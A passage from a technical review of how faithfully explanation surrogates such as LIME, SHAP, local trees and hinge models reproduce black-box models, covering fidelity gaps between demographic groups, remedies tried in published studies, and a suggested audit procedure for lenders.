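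Mhasawade and colleagues attribute the differences from the simulation partly to nonlinear relationships in Adult. This is plausible but hard to check, because the possible causes can't be varied one at a time in real data. Logistic regression's gap was 4.6 to 6.3 points in the experiment on sex and 1.3 to 1.7 in the one on nationality, although its accuracy was nearly the same in both. The main reported difference between the experiments is that the one on sex used equal numbers of men and women for training. Whatever the reason, the gap differed more between the experiments than it did when sex or nationality was included or omitted as a feature, so the simulation's ranking of causes may not carry over to a real data set.

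Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether a group's share of the training data causes the gap, by duplicating members of smaller groups until all groups were the same size. For LIME on neural networks, the gap in class agreement fell from 12.2 to 6.7 points for the law students, barely changed on Adult (20.6 to 19.1), and rose from 2.4 to 4.6 for the criminal defendants. The rise could be due to chance, but underrepresentation doesn't look like the main cause of the gap.

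### Changing the black box, the features or the explainer

Balagopalan and colleagues noticed that fidelity gaps were largest on Adult and the law-school data, where they describe the black boxes as the least fair. But which black boxes are least fair depends on the measure. The neural network for the defendants had a demographic parity gap of 21.8 points, more than the 16.1 on Adult and 13.7 for the law students, yet LIME's fidelity gap for the defendants was only 2.4 points. Differences in the black box's accuracy between groups match the pattern better. They were over 11 points for the networks on Adult and the law-school data and under 3 for the other two. However, a black box can evidently be much less accurate for one group without being hard to approximate there, since the logistic regressions on Adult and the law-school data had equally large accuracy differences but LIME gaps of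 only 2.4 and 1.5 points.

To test the link directly, the team trained fairer neural networks for the law students and the intensive-care patients. During training, a second model tried to recover the protected attribute from the network's predictions, and the network learned to prevent this. The parity gap fell from 14 to 9 points for the law students and from 2 to 0.6 for the patients. The team then refitted the two global surrogates, the generalised additive model (GAM) and the decision tree. The fidelity gaps, in percentage points, were:

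| Data and surrogate | Class agreement, original | Class agreement, fairer network | AUROC, original | AUROC, fairer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students, GAM | 7.3 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Law students, tree | 7.4 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Intensive care, GAM | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Intensive care, tree | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

Something other than fairness may have caused the large drop from 7.4 to 0.8. The fairer law-school network performed worse overall, and pushing its parity gap close to 1 point made it predict that over 99% of students would pass the bar. A surrogate can more easily match a network's predicted class when the network's output is nearly constant. This doesn't help as much with AUROC, which depends on ranking the few predicted failures correctly, and the tree's AUROC gap rose on both data sets. The experiment, which didn't include LIME, shows that changing the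 black box can change the gap, but the debiasing altered too many things at once to identify the reason.

The team next removed information about the group by keeping only features with no measurable mutual information with the protected attribute, meaning that no single feature helps to guess the group. This made the law-school explanations trivial, so only the intensive-care result is informative. With ten features, guessing a patient's sex was barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.54), and the gaps in class agreement for the two global surrogates fell to between 0 and 0.6 points.

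This is almost guaranteed, because there is no location part if the features are distributed identically in both groups, and no within-region part if the models don't receive the protected attribute and the regions are small enough. The result is a useful check on that reasoning, but it doesn't show which of the removed features mattered, or why.

AUROC gaps of up to 6.6 points remained for the tree. These may well be noise, because the black box predicted death for only about 3% of patients, or about 60 people in the test set. With about 30 of them per sex and an AUROC of around 0.85, chance alone would produce a typical gap of about 5 points. The features may also have revealed more about sex together than individually.

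The clearest evidence of the explainer's role in these gaps comes from an experiment that varied the length of explanations while keeping the people and the black box the same. When Balagopalan and colleagues let LIME and SHAP use fewer features, the gaps between groups grew on the intensive-care data, and they report similar trends elsewhere. With fewer features, even SHAP had a gap, which fits the earlier example of how a shared limit on length can create one. The relationship between length and gap size was less regular for the global surrogates.

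The team also varied the spread of LIME's perturbed inputs from 0.001 to 20, and the gaps between groups were small at both extremes. At the widest setting, LIME matched the black box at the explained input for nearly everybody, because most of the other perturbed inputs were too far away to have much weight. The small gap at that setting reflects the weakness of point agreement as a measure of fidelity, so widening the spread does not fix the gap.

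### Errors that follow feature values

The best illustration of how location in input space can produce a gap between groups is a study of explanations written by language models. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained random forests without protected attributes on four data sets about credit, jobs and education. They gave five language models, none of them among today's strongest, the three most important SHAP features for each unfavourable prediction and asked for an explanation in plain English. They then checked whether each explanation gave the right feature values, directions and order of importance. This check measures faithfulness to SHAP's output, not to the random forests themselves.

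In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. But GPT-4o mini, one of the smaller models, presented it as a reason against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated more experience as better. This error had nothing to do with sex, but 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. The model gave the correct direction of the most important feature's effect for 37% of women and 70% of men.

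If short experience was the most important feature for everyone who had it, the difference in shares accounts for roughly 21 points of that 33-point gap under the decomposition. The other 12 points come from the remaining employees, among whom accuracy would have been about 73% for women and 93% for men.

To test whether the models were reacting to the protected attribute itself, Van den Bulck and colleagues changed only that attribute in the prompt. Younger employees tended to have little experience, and GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for only 34% of them. Relabelling them as older left this almost unchanged, at 32%. When every prompt gave the same age group, the figures were 31% for young employees and 68% for older ones. The difference was therefore caused by the employees' other feature values rather than the age label.

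The two most expensive models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no significant differences in faithfulness between groups. They rarely made the errors that affected the smaller models, so it mattered little which group had the values that caused those errors. But each data set had only 100 people, so small differences could have gone unnoticed.

The protected attribute did affect the texts in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6's texts for 38% of non-white law-school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, included a statement that race or gender had played no role in the decision. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white cut their figure to 10%. These disclaimers used up part of the 250-word limit. The texts for non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the less important features when the prompt gave their race and 28% when it did not.

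### Whether any study has separated the two parts

None of these studies separates the part of a surrogate fidelity gap that comes from where each group lies in input space from the part that comes from differences between groups within the same region. Mhasawade and colleagues vary the causes of the gap but report only group averages. When the black box doesn't receive the protected attribute, it follows from the argument above that location accounts for all of the gap except chance, but nobody has mapped which regions produce the gap on Adult or the law-school data.

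Working with text, Dhaini and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of gender, because their paired sentences differ only in the gendered words. But the correct class changes along with those words, which confounds the comparison in both the stereotype and gender tasks.

The swap that Van den Bulck and colleagues used would also work for LIME. If a black box uses sex as an input, an auditor can change only the sex of each applicant, rerun the black box and LIME, and compare the fidelity scores. Any consistent change would belong to the within-region part. If the black box doesn't use sex, the swap can't change anything, and the auditor has to look instead at which applicants have low scores and what features they share.

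## Choosing a surrogate to suit the region

When a linear surrogate has low fidelity for some applicants, a lender can use a nonlinear one for them. It will usually fit better, but it is harder to understand. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) cites psychological studies in which people could keep about seven separate items in short-term memory but could reason about only four or five that interact. LIME's ten coefficients are easier to follow than those limits suggest, because a reader can consider them one at a time. If the effect of income depends on debt, the reader has to consider both together.

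### One interaction, five surrogates

Take the earlier black box $f = x_1x_2$ at the origin, with perturbations of standard deviation 1. These are the best scores that five kinds of surrogate can reach:

| Surrogate | R² | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | A blank bar chart |
| Plain tree with four leaves | 0.41 | Four rules, each with a typical output |
| One split, with a linear model on each side | 0.64 | Two bar charts and a rule for choosing between them |
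| Three splits, with a linear model in each part | 0.88 | Four bar charts |
| Linear plus a product term | 1 | One number, and the news that each feature's effect depends on the other |

Suppose the split is at $x_1 = 0$. On the right-hand side $x_1$ averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, so the best linear model there is $0.80\,x_2$. On the left it is $-0.80\,x_2$. The error on the right is $(x_1 - 0.80)\,x_2$, and its mean square equals the variance of $x_1$ within that half, which is $1 - 2/\pi = 0.36$. The output's total variance is 1, so R² is 0.64. Further splits on $x_1$ raise R² by shrinking this variance, but it takes about 16 regions to reach 0.99.

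A plain tree predicts a constant in each leaf. With cuts at zero on both features, the constants are ±0.64 and R² is 0.64², or 0.41. The usual tree-growing algorithm may not find these cuts, because it picks each cut for its immediate improvement in fit. No first cut improves the fit here, since the output averages zero on both sides of it. In a finite sample, the algorithm would choose the first cut by chance.

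The product term fits perfectly here because the black box is a product, but in practice nobody knows in advance which product to add. Ten features have 45 products and 10 squares, on top of the 10 linear terms. The lasso can pick out a few of these from 5,000 samples but not reliably from 50. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* warns that quadratic surrogates may be less interpretable. That is surely true of a surrogate with 65 coefficients, but one product term adds little difficulty, since most applicants can use a sentence like "A raise helps you more if your debt is low."

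Quadratic terms also remove the second-order error derived earlier for smooth models, but they help little with a black box whose output changes in steps, such as a random forest.

### Local trees, plain and neural

A decision tree suits regions where the black box's boundary follows thresholds on individual features. *bLIMEy* (Sokol et al., 2019) compares a linear surrogate with a local decision tree for explaining a random forest on the half-moons data. The linear surrogate gave the two features weights of −1.10 and 0.69, and its straight boundary put part of one crescent in the wrong class. The tree followed the forest's boundary closely and predicted blue if the horizontal feature was at most 0.265 or the vertical one was above 0.609. Sokol and colleagues describe the explained point as carefully selected and compare the surrogates visually, so the example shows that a tree can do better,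 but not how often it does.

Sokol and colleagues recommend a linear surrogate for someone who wants to know how much each feature matters, and a tree for someone who wants conditions. The reader of a tree needs only the path from the root to the applicant's leaf, which they extract as the explanation in *FAT Forensics*, and a path of three conditions is easy to follow. A later method, *LIMEtree* (2020), fits one tree to the probabilities of several classes at once, so the same conditions can explain why the black box chose one class and not another. The tree's probability estimates usually don't add up to 1, because it models each one as a separate number.

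A tree can also fit much worse than a linear surrogate. Suppose the black box is a sum of ten independent, equally important features, each spread evenly over its range. Each feature contributes a tenth of the variance, and splitting it at its median captures three quarters of that share. A tree five levels deep, with 32 leaves, can split five of the features this way and reach an R² of 0.375, compared with 1 for a linear surrogate.

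The tests in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* include two such cases. The paper's method, NDT-LIME, fits an ordinary decision tree to the perturbed inputs, then rewrites it as a small neural network with one unit per split and one per leaf. It replaces each hard yes-or-no split with a smooth curve and adjusts all the splits together to reduce the weighted squared error. The black box in every test was a neural network with four hidden layers. The last column shows GLIME, which keeps the linear surrogate but samples from the local neighbourhood.

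| Data set | Linear LIME | Plain tree | Neural tree | GLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.825 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.640 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.420 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.510 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.590 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.465 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.907 |
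| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.913 |

The neural tree has the highest R² on six of the eight data sets, by a wide margin on California housing. On diabetes and Ames housing, the network was close to linear around most inputs, so replacing the linear surrogate with the plain tree's step function lowered R² by more than 0.3. The neural tree recovered that loss on diabetes but not on Ames housing. GLIME beat the plain tree on six data sets, so a lender with a poor LIME score should probably fix the sampling before giving up on a linear surrogate.

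These scores may favour the flexible surrogates. The paper defines fidelity as R² on perturbed samples around the input but doesn't require those samples to be held out from fitting, and a flexible model gains most from being scored on the data it was fitted to. The linear scores are also puzzling given the paper's test of network depth, described earlier. In that test, linear R² often fell below 0.2 for networks with three or more hidden layers, but every linear score in the table above is higher than 0.2, even though the network has four.

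The neural tree takes more computation because each explanation requires training a small network. It is also less stable. The average similarity between repeated explanations of the same input fell from 0.980 to 0.816 on the digits and from 0.994 to 0.943 on Iris, though it stayed above 0.97 on five of the other six data sets. The paper suggests that this variation can raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help someone who ran the method many times and kept the best result, but an applicant normally gets one run.

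A more serious problem for the reader is that a smooth split sends an input partly down both branches. At the setting used in the tests, a unit that would output 1 under a hard split initially outputs only 0.46 for an input 0.5 above the threshold. According to the paper, one can still trace a path from root to leaf, but this works only if the fine-tuning makes the splits sharp again.

The alternative is to show the applicant only feature weights, which the paper defines as the neural tree's gradient at the explained input. The R² of 0.960 on California housing measures how well the full tree fits the neighbourhood. A linear model with those weights can't fit it better than the best linear model does, and linear LIME scored 0.297.

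### Lines that bend

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* introduces HF-LIME, a method that lets each feature's line bend. It builds the surrogate from hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a chosen value and rise in a straight line on the other. With a hinge at a debt of 20, for example, the surrogate could give debt a small effect up to 20 and a large one above it. The method also samples from a ball around the applicant, choosing a random direction and then a distance, instead of sampling the whole population and reweighting.

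HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average, across five data sets, three black boxes and six kernel widths. LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way but fits a straight line, had already cut LIME's error by 47%, so most of the gain was possible without hinges. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's.

LIME was also a weak baseline in this test. At its default width, its typical error for the neural network on the breast cancer data was 0.985. Because the black box's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a surrogate that always returned 0.5 would have a typical error of at most 0.5.

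The comparison between LEMON and HF-LIME isolates the effect of the hinges, and it depends heavily on the black box. These are typical errors at LIME's default width:

| Data set | Random forest, line | Random forest, hinges | Neural network, line | Neural network, hinges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
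| Credit | 0.145 | 0.090 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Liver | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

For random forests, hinges cut the error by between 27% and 48%. For neural networks, they cut it by only 4% on the diabetes and credit data and raised it by about a quarter on the breast cancer data. The breast cancer data set has 32 features, and the search for hinges may have left out some that a plain linear fit used. A typical error of 0.3 on the credit data is also poor, whichever surrogate is used.

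One bend per feature is easy to read if the applicant sees the curve. But HF-LIME aggregates the hinge coefficients into one number per feature, which can lose the bend. Suppose the black box is $|x|$, which a pair of hinges at zero reproduces exactly with coefficients of 1 and 1. Summing the coefficients would give the feature a score of 2, although the slope is −1 on one side and +1 on the other. As with the neural tree, fidelity is then measured on a surrogate that the reader isn't shown.

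### One simple model for each region

A lender can also divide the input space into regions, fit one simple model in each, and give everyone in a region the same coefficients. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, studied trees that do this, with a linear model in every leaf. Ideally the splits account for the interactions between features, so each feature has one fixed effect within a region. A related method, REPID, plots a feature's effect separately in each region and splits where the effect differs most between individuals. K-LIME forms its regions by clustering similar inputs without using the black box's output, so its borders may miss the places where the slope of that output changes.

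Herbinger and colleagues tested four tree-growing algorithms on simulated data, with 1,000 cases for fitting and 500 for testing. In one scenario the outcome was $x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_2x_3$ plus a little noise, with every feature spread evenly from −1 to 1. For a black box that had the right formula, trees with about two leaves had an R² of 0.963 and trees with about 16 had 0.999. The 0.963 is less impressive than it looks, because the interaction accounts for only 15% of the variance and one linear model for the whole space would already reach 0.85. The first split captures three quarters of the remaining variance, and later splits capture nearly all the rest.

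In another scenario, the effect of $x_2$ depended on a yes-or-no feature and on whether $x_1$ was above its average, so four regions describe it exactly. Two of the algorithms, SLIM and GUIDE, produced a four-leaf tree in every run at the setting reported for a boosted-tree black box. The other two, MOB and CTree, tended to split on $x_2$ itself, needed many more leaves and still fitted less well. On smooth interactions, however, MOB and CTree gave more stable trees with about the same fidelity.

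Herbinger and colleagues therefore recommend SLIM or GUIDE when the interactions involve subgroups, and MOB or CTree when they are smooth. For smooth interactions, they also advise comparing the results with additive models that include a few pairwise terms, because interpretability falls very quickly as the number of regions grows. In the product example above, for instance, one such term replaced a great many splits.

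A reader of a regional surrogate needs one rule that identifies the region and one bar chart that applies within it. An auditor can check a dozen regional models by hand, but not a separate surrogate for every applicant. However, two nearly identical applicants on opposite sides of a border get different coefficients, and a small change in the data can move the border. The fitting also gives no particular applicant extra weight, so a regional model with an excellent R² may still be wrong about the person asking for an explanation.

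### Rules and explanations that state their limits

Anchors, described earlier, are rules given with their error rate. Koriche and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model approves an applicant. A rule that guaranteed the approval might need six conditions. A rule with only two conditions, an income of at least 65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income, might hold for 98% of the applicants who meet both. The shorter rule is easier to remember, and the reader knows how often it fails.

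A rule applies only to applicants who meet its conditions, so it should also come with its coverage, the share of applicants who meet them. Coverage is lowest where the black box's output changes quickly. In the product example, the rule "both features are positive" guarantees a positive output and covers a quarter of the perturbed inputs. For someone at the origin, no rule whose conditions form a box centred on their own data predicts the sign of the output better than chance.

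Rules also can't express how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Koriche and colleagues' own method does this with a linear surrogate $w$ that has at most $k$ non-zero weights. It codes an applicant's yes-or-no features as +1 and −1, and the surrogate must match the black box exactly at that applicant, so $w \cdot x = f(x)$. In their example, a loan rate of 8% breaks down into −3 percentage points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history.

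We can relate the fidelity of such a surrogate to the error rate of a rule. We draw inputs $z$ near the applicant $x$ so that each feature independently keeps its value from $x$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$. A larger $\sigma$ means a tighter neighbourhood, unlike a larger kernel width.

1. All $k$ features in the surrogate keep their values with probability $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$. The surrogate then gives $z$ and $x$ the same output, so it does so with at least this probability.
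2. Whenever it does, $w \cdot z = f(x)$. The surrogate's error at $z$ is then exactly the difference between $f(z)$ and $f(x)$.
3. Among the inputs that the surrogate treats like the applicant, the average error is therefore at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the surrogate's overall error.

With four features and $\sigma = 2$, the multiplier is 1.7. If the black box returns only decisions and the overall error is 0.01, at most 1.7% of the inputs that the surrogate treats like the applicant can get a different decision. With $\sigma = 0$, the neighbourhood is the whole space, the multiplier is 16 and the limit is 16%. LIME doesn't meet the matching condition, and Koriche and colleagues found that it systematically missed the black box's output at the explained input. Its overall error was sometimes lower because it didn't have to match that output and so had more freedom to fit, but Koriche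 and colleagues' surrogates did better on the inputs treated like the applicant.

Another approach keeps an ordinary LIME or SHAP explanation and reports how far it holds. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that searches for the largest box centred on the applicant in which the explanation's error never exceeds a limit. The algorithm samples points in a box, then enlarges the box if none of them exceeds the limit and shrinks it otherwise. If the error exceeds the limit in 1% of a box, the chance that 1,000 uniform samples all miss that part is about 1 in 20,000. If it does so in only 0.1%, the chance is 37%, so the algorithm can easily miss small pockets of error.

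In the product example, the blank explanation is within 0.25 of the truth when both features are between −0.5 and 0.5. Only 15% of the perturbed inputs fall in that range. An applicant told this knows that the blank chart applies to very small changes.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on data including applications for home equity loans. LIME's boxes were typically much larger than SHAP's, which fits with SHAP being exact at the applicant's own data and LIME averaging over a neighbourhood. For one applicant, LIME's error was over the limit even at that point, so the method returned a region for SHAP but none for LIME. Their limit of 0.25 is lenient for a probability, since an error of that size could reverse many decisions.

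The box can also be off-centre, extending further from the applicant in some directions than in others. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) searches for such boxes and finds ones with orders of magnitude more volume than a simple greedy search does. This should help when, say, an explanation holds for almost any income but only a narrow range of debt.

### A test with a known answer

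Han and colleagues propose a test that rules out some of these options. If the black box belongs to the surrogate's family, the method should return the black box. For example, a method that explains a linear model with a linear surrogate should get the weights right for at least one setting of its noise.

When the model being explained is linear, several popular methods don't recover its weights for continuous features. C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, which add noise to the input, do recover them. But LIME in its on-or-off form (which either keeps a feature or sets it to zero), KernelSHAP (the regression version of SHAP) and integrated gradients recover each weight multiplied by the feature's value. If a linear model adds 0.005 to the score per thousand of income, these methods give an income coefficient of 0.26 for someone who earns 52 thousand and 0.52 for someone who earns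 104 thousand. Both numbers are correct as contributions to the score, but an applicant who read either one as the effect of a raise would be badly misled.

On-or-off noise can also miss a feature completely. It tests only the applicant's value and zero, so if the black box's output rises and falls between those two points but is the same at both, the feature appears to have no effect.

Han and colleagues therefore recommend methods with additive noise for continuous inputs, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion (removing one feature at a time) for binary ones. They consider none of the eight methods they studied suitable for features with several discrete values, and suggest designing a new one. The recommendations don't cover data that mix all three types, as most lenders' data do.

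The test is a minimum requirement, since passing it on a linear model doesn't show how a method will do on a complicated one. It can also be extended to richer surrogates. A lender who suspects thresholds, interactions or subgroups can build a small artificial black box with that structure and check which surrogate recovers it. A plain tree would fail on a linear model, much as it did on the diabetes data.

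### An order of work

For a particular applicant, the steps could go as follows.

1. **Name the neighbourhood.** Decide which inputs the explanation should cover, such as real applicants with similar finances, before looking at any scores. Otherwise it is too easy to choose the neighbourhood that flatters the surrogate.
2. **Score the surrogate at the applicant and around them.** Use new points from the chosen neighbourhood, and record the error at the applicant, the typical error nearby and R². Repeat the explanation with different random seeds. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* uses ten repetitions per case and measures how much the coefficients vary.
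3. **Find out why the score is low.** If the coefficients change a lot between seeds, or the score is much worse on new points than on the fitting points, the problem is sampling. If they are steady, halve the width and refit. For a smooth black box with a clear slope, the ratio $(1-R^2)/R^2$ should fall to about a quarter, so an R² of 0.5 would rise to about 0.8. If R² falls instead, the black box probably has steps. If it stays near zero while the output varies, suspect a flat point with an interaction, like the origin in the product example.
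4. **Adapt the surrogate, starting with the smallest change.** Draw more samples, or draw them inside the neighbourhood or near the decision boundary if the question is about the decision. Fit the log-odds if the black box's probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Narrow the width only if the narrower neighbourhood still answers the applicant's question. After that, try one product term or one bend for smooth curvature, and a split or a rule for steps. Then score the explanation in the form that the applicant will see.
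5. **If fidelity is still low, withhold the explanation or use an interpretable model for the decision.**

The last step, withholding the explanation, is controversial. The argument for it is that a wrong explanation can do more harm than none, because it looks like a right one and people act on it. An approximation may also fall short of what the law requires, and the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) says that LIME may be unsuitable where a decision legally needs a complete explanation. Dhurandhar and colleagues' method already withholds an explanation, in effect, when it returns no region.

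But a refused applicant still needs reasons, and low fidelity doesn't excuse a lender from a duty to give them. Withholding explanations would also mostly affect people in curved regions, who may belong disproportionately to one group. A low R² alone doesn't justify withholding an explanation, since the applicant may be in a flat region, where no small change would help.

Instead of using a surrogate, the lender can also change the applicant's debt from 8 to 5, rerun the black box and report the new result. That result is exact however curved the black box is, but it covers only that change.

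Making the decision with an interpretable model removes the problem of fidelity, because the model is its own explanation, but such a model may be less accurate. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, a linear regression predicted real costs less accurately than the neural network did. Lower accuracy also harms people, for instance through wrong refusals.

One compromise is a hybrid, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes as an interpretable model for one region of the input space coupled with a black box. The obvious design would use the interpretable model where it already agrees with the black box, but this leaves the black box handling the people whose predictions are hardest to explain.

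A lender could instead compare a simple model with the black box on real outcomes in the region where surrogates fail. If the simple model predicts about as well, the black box's extra curvature isn't improving predictions, and the lender can replace it in that region with little loss of accuracy. If the simple model is clearly worse, the curvature reflects something real about those applicants, and the lender has good reason to keep the black box and answer their questions one change at a time.

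## Reducing gaps and auditing an explainer before use

A fidelity gap harms people when it leads whoever reads the explanations to make worse decisions about one group. Balagopalan and colleagues estimated the size of this harm by simulating a law school admissions officer. The officer saw a black box's prediction of whether each applicant would pass the bar exam, along with an explanation, and admitted the applicants who seemed likely to pass. Average fidelity stayed at 85%, while the gap between this average and each sex's fidelity varied from 0 to 15 points. As the gap grew, the officer's decisions became less accurate for the sex with the poorer explanations. For 60,000 applicants a year, they estimated that unequal explanations would lead to more than 200 wrong admissions or rejections.

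The result depends on four probabilities:

| Black box | Explanation | Chance that the officer decides correctly | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Faithful | 0.928 | User study |
| Right | Poor | 0.90 | Assumption |
| Wrong | Faithful | 0.650 | User study |
| Wrong | Poor | 0.68 | Assumption |

In the user study, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of beer reviews with help from LIME. Balagopalan and colleagues chose the other two values because they seemed reasonable. A poor explanation might make the officer doubt a correct prediction, but it might also expose a wrong one.

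The 200 probably comes from a calculation like this one. Suppose the black box is right for 95% of applicants, which it could achieve by predicting that everybody passes. A faithful explanation raises the officer's accuracy by 0.95 × 2.8 − 0.05 × 3.0, or about 2.5 points. At the largest gap, fidelity is 100% for one sex and 70% for the other, so the officer's accuracy differs by 0.30 × 2.5, or about 0.76 points. With 30,000 applicants of each sex, that is a difference of about 230 wrong decisions.

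The total number of wrong decisions doesn't change, however, because average fidelity is fixed. Compared with equal fidelity, one sex receives about 113 more wrong decisions and the other about 113 fewer. The 30-point difference in fidelity between the sexes is also larger than any gap Balagopalan and colleagues measured between two groups. With a 2-point difference, the sexes' totals would differ by only about 15 wrong decisions. The assumed values matter just as much, since changing the 0.90 to 0.91 would cut the 230 to about 140. Balagopalan and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and ask for real user studies.

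*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) found in experiments that laypeople's trust in an explanation tended to follow its faithfulness to the model, while experts' trust tended to follow its agreement with what they already knew. Admissions officers are closer to experts, so they might trust an unfaithful explanation that sounds right, which would undermine the assumption that poor explanations help expose wrong predictions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), non-experts in the United States made parole decisions with explanations that flagged discrimination in denying parole. They benefited from this warning about the model, but receiving a warning is different from receiving less faithful explanations for one group. Van den Bulck and colleagues leave open whether the differences they found affect how applicants understand, trust or contest decisions.

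### Refitting LIME where it disagrees

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to narrow LIME's fidelity gaps with Just Train Twice, a method that trains a model, then trains it again with more weight on the examples it got wrong.

1. Fit the usual surrogate to the perturbed inputs.
2. Find the perturbed inputs where the surrogate and the black box fall on opposite sides of 0.5.
3. Multiply the weights of those inputs by a constant and refit.

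The method suits LIME because it doesn't require group labels for perturbed inputs, which are synthetic and usually belong to no group. Balagopalan and colleagues used group labels only to choose the settings that gave the highest fidelity for the worst-served group.

The six-row loan example from the first section shows what the refit can and can't do. The first surrogate disagrees with the black box on rows B and C. Multiplying their weights by five gives these outputs:

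| Row | Black box | First fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| A | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The refit corrects B and C but gets D wrong, so the surrogate now agrees on five rows instead of four. No choice of weights would get both C and D right, because LIME's bins make them identical. The squared error under the original weights rises from 0.022 to 0.028. No refit could lower this error, because the first fit already minimized it on these points. Just Train Twice can therefore improve agreement on decisions, but it can't bring the surrogate's probabilities closer to the black box's on average across the fitting points.

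When the black boxes were neural networks, the method narrowed the gaps on three of the four data sets and made no difference on the fourth, which covers criminal defendants. When the black box was a logistic regression, the gaps were already small. Balagopalan and colleagues measured these gaps in AUROC. On Adult, the refit reduced the gap from 3.0 points with ordinary LIME to between 1 and 2 points. They don't report how the refit affected the gap in class agreement, which was much larger at 20.6 points.

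Only the improvement on Adult was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. This is less damning than it sounds, because if this test used five runs, like their others, a two-sided signed-rank test could not have given a p-value below 0.0625. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* also points out that it is unclear why the method helped on some data sets and not on others.

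### Rebalancing and penalties

For global surrogates, Balagopalan and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, duplicating members of smaller groups in the data used to fit the decision tree until every group was the same size. This mostly failed to narrow the gaps. On the intensive-care data, it looked promising for the neural network but substantially widened the gap for logistic regression. Duplicating people makes errors on their group count for more when the tree is fitted, but it doesn't give a small tree more splits to avoid those errors.

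Dai and colleagues (2021) proposed adding a fairness penalty, $\psi$, to LIME's objective, so that the chosen surrogate minimises

$$L + \lambda_1\Omega + \lambda_2\psi.$$

The new penalty is the absolute difference between the black box's demographic parity gap and the surrogate's, computed on the perturbed inputs around the input being explained. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. They tested the method on criminal justice data with a three-layer neural network, using different numbers of perturbed inputs. They call the results promising, but the score they report is $\psi$, which the method minimises directly. They don't report the method's effect on fidelity.

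The penalty can't improve overall fidelity on the fitting points. Ordinary LIME already picks the surrogate with the smallest $L + \lambda_1\Omega$, so among surrogates of the same length, adding a third term can only leave $L$ unchanged or raise it. The penalty might still improve fidelity for one group while reducing it for another.

The penalty might also make things worse for everyone, because it acts on signed errors. By the parity theorem, when parity uses average outputs, $\psi$ is the difference between the two groups' mean residuals. Suppose a surrogate is 0.10 too high on average for one group and correct on average for the other. The penalty would fall to zero if the surrogate became 0.10 too high for both groups, or if it had errors of +0.3 and −0.3 that cancelled within each group.

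The penalty on average outputs has no effect in the common case where the surrogate is fitted by weighted least squares and includes group membership as a feature. The weighted residuals then average zero within each group, so the surrogate already preserves the parity gap under those weights. A mismatch can remain in Dai and colleagues' parity measure, which counts yes-or-no decisions. If group membership isn't among the perturbed features, the perturbed inputs have no groups, so there is no parity gap to compute.

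Several newer remedies change the black box instead of the explainer. Popoola and Sheppard propose two. FairX adds a term to the training loss that penalises the model if its explanations change when a person's group changes. FEU uses an evolutionary search to balance several goals, including making explanations similarly stable across groups. These methods aim for similar reasoning across groups, but this doesn't guarantee that a linear surrogate reproduces the resulting model equally well for each group.

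When Talukdar and colleagues narrowed the plausibility gaps of their text classifier, average plausibility also rose, so there was no trade-off between equality and quality, at least on that measure. They did not measure surrogate fidelity.

Van den Bulck and colleagues studied explanations that a language model writes from SHAP values. They found no significant group differences when they combined either of the two most expensive models with prompts that withheld protected attributes. They worry that fair explanations will therefore depend on what an institution can afford. A lender that runs a small model on its own computers to protect applicants' data may give those applicants less faithful explanations.

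None of these remedies is reliable enough to apply without checking the result. For local surrogates, it is probably better to start by finding the people with low fidelity scores and changing the sampling or the surrogate for them, as in the previous section.

### Running an audit

An auditor should choose the groups, the fidelity scores and the neighbourhood before seeing any results, and should test on people whose data was not used to choose LIME's settings. The explainer should run exactly as it will in use, with the same limit on the number of features, because that limit alone can create a fidelity gap.

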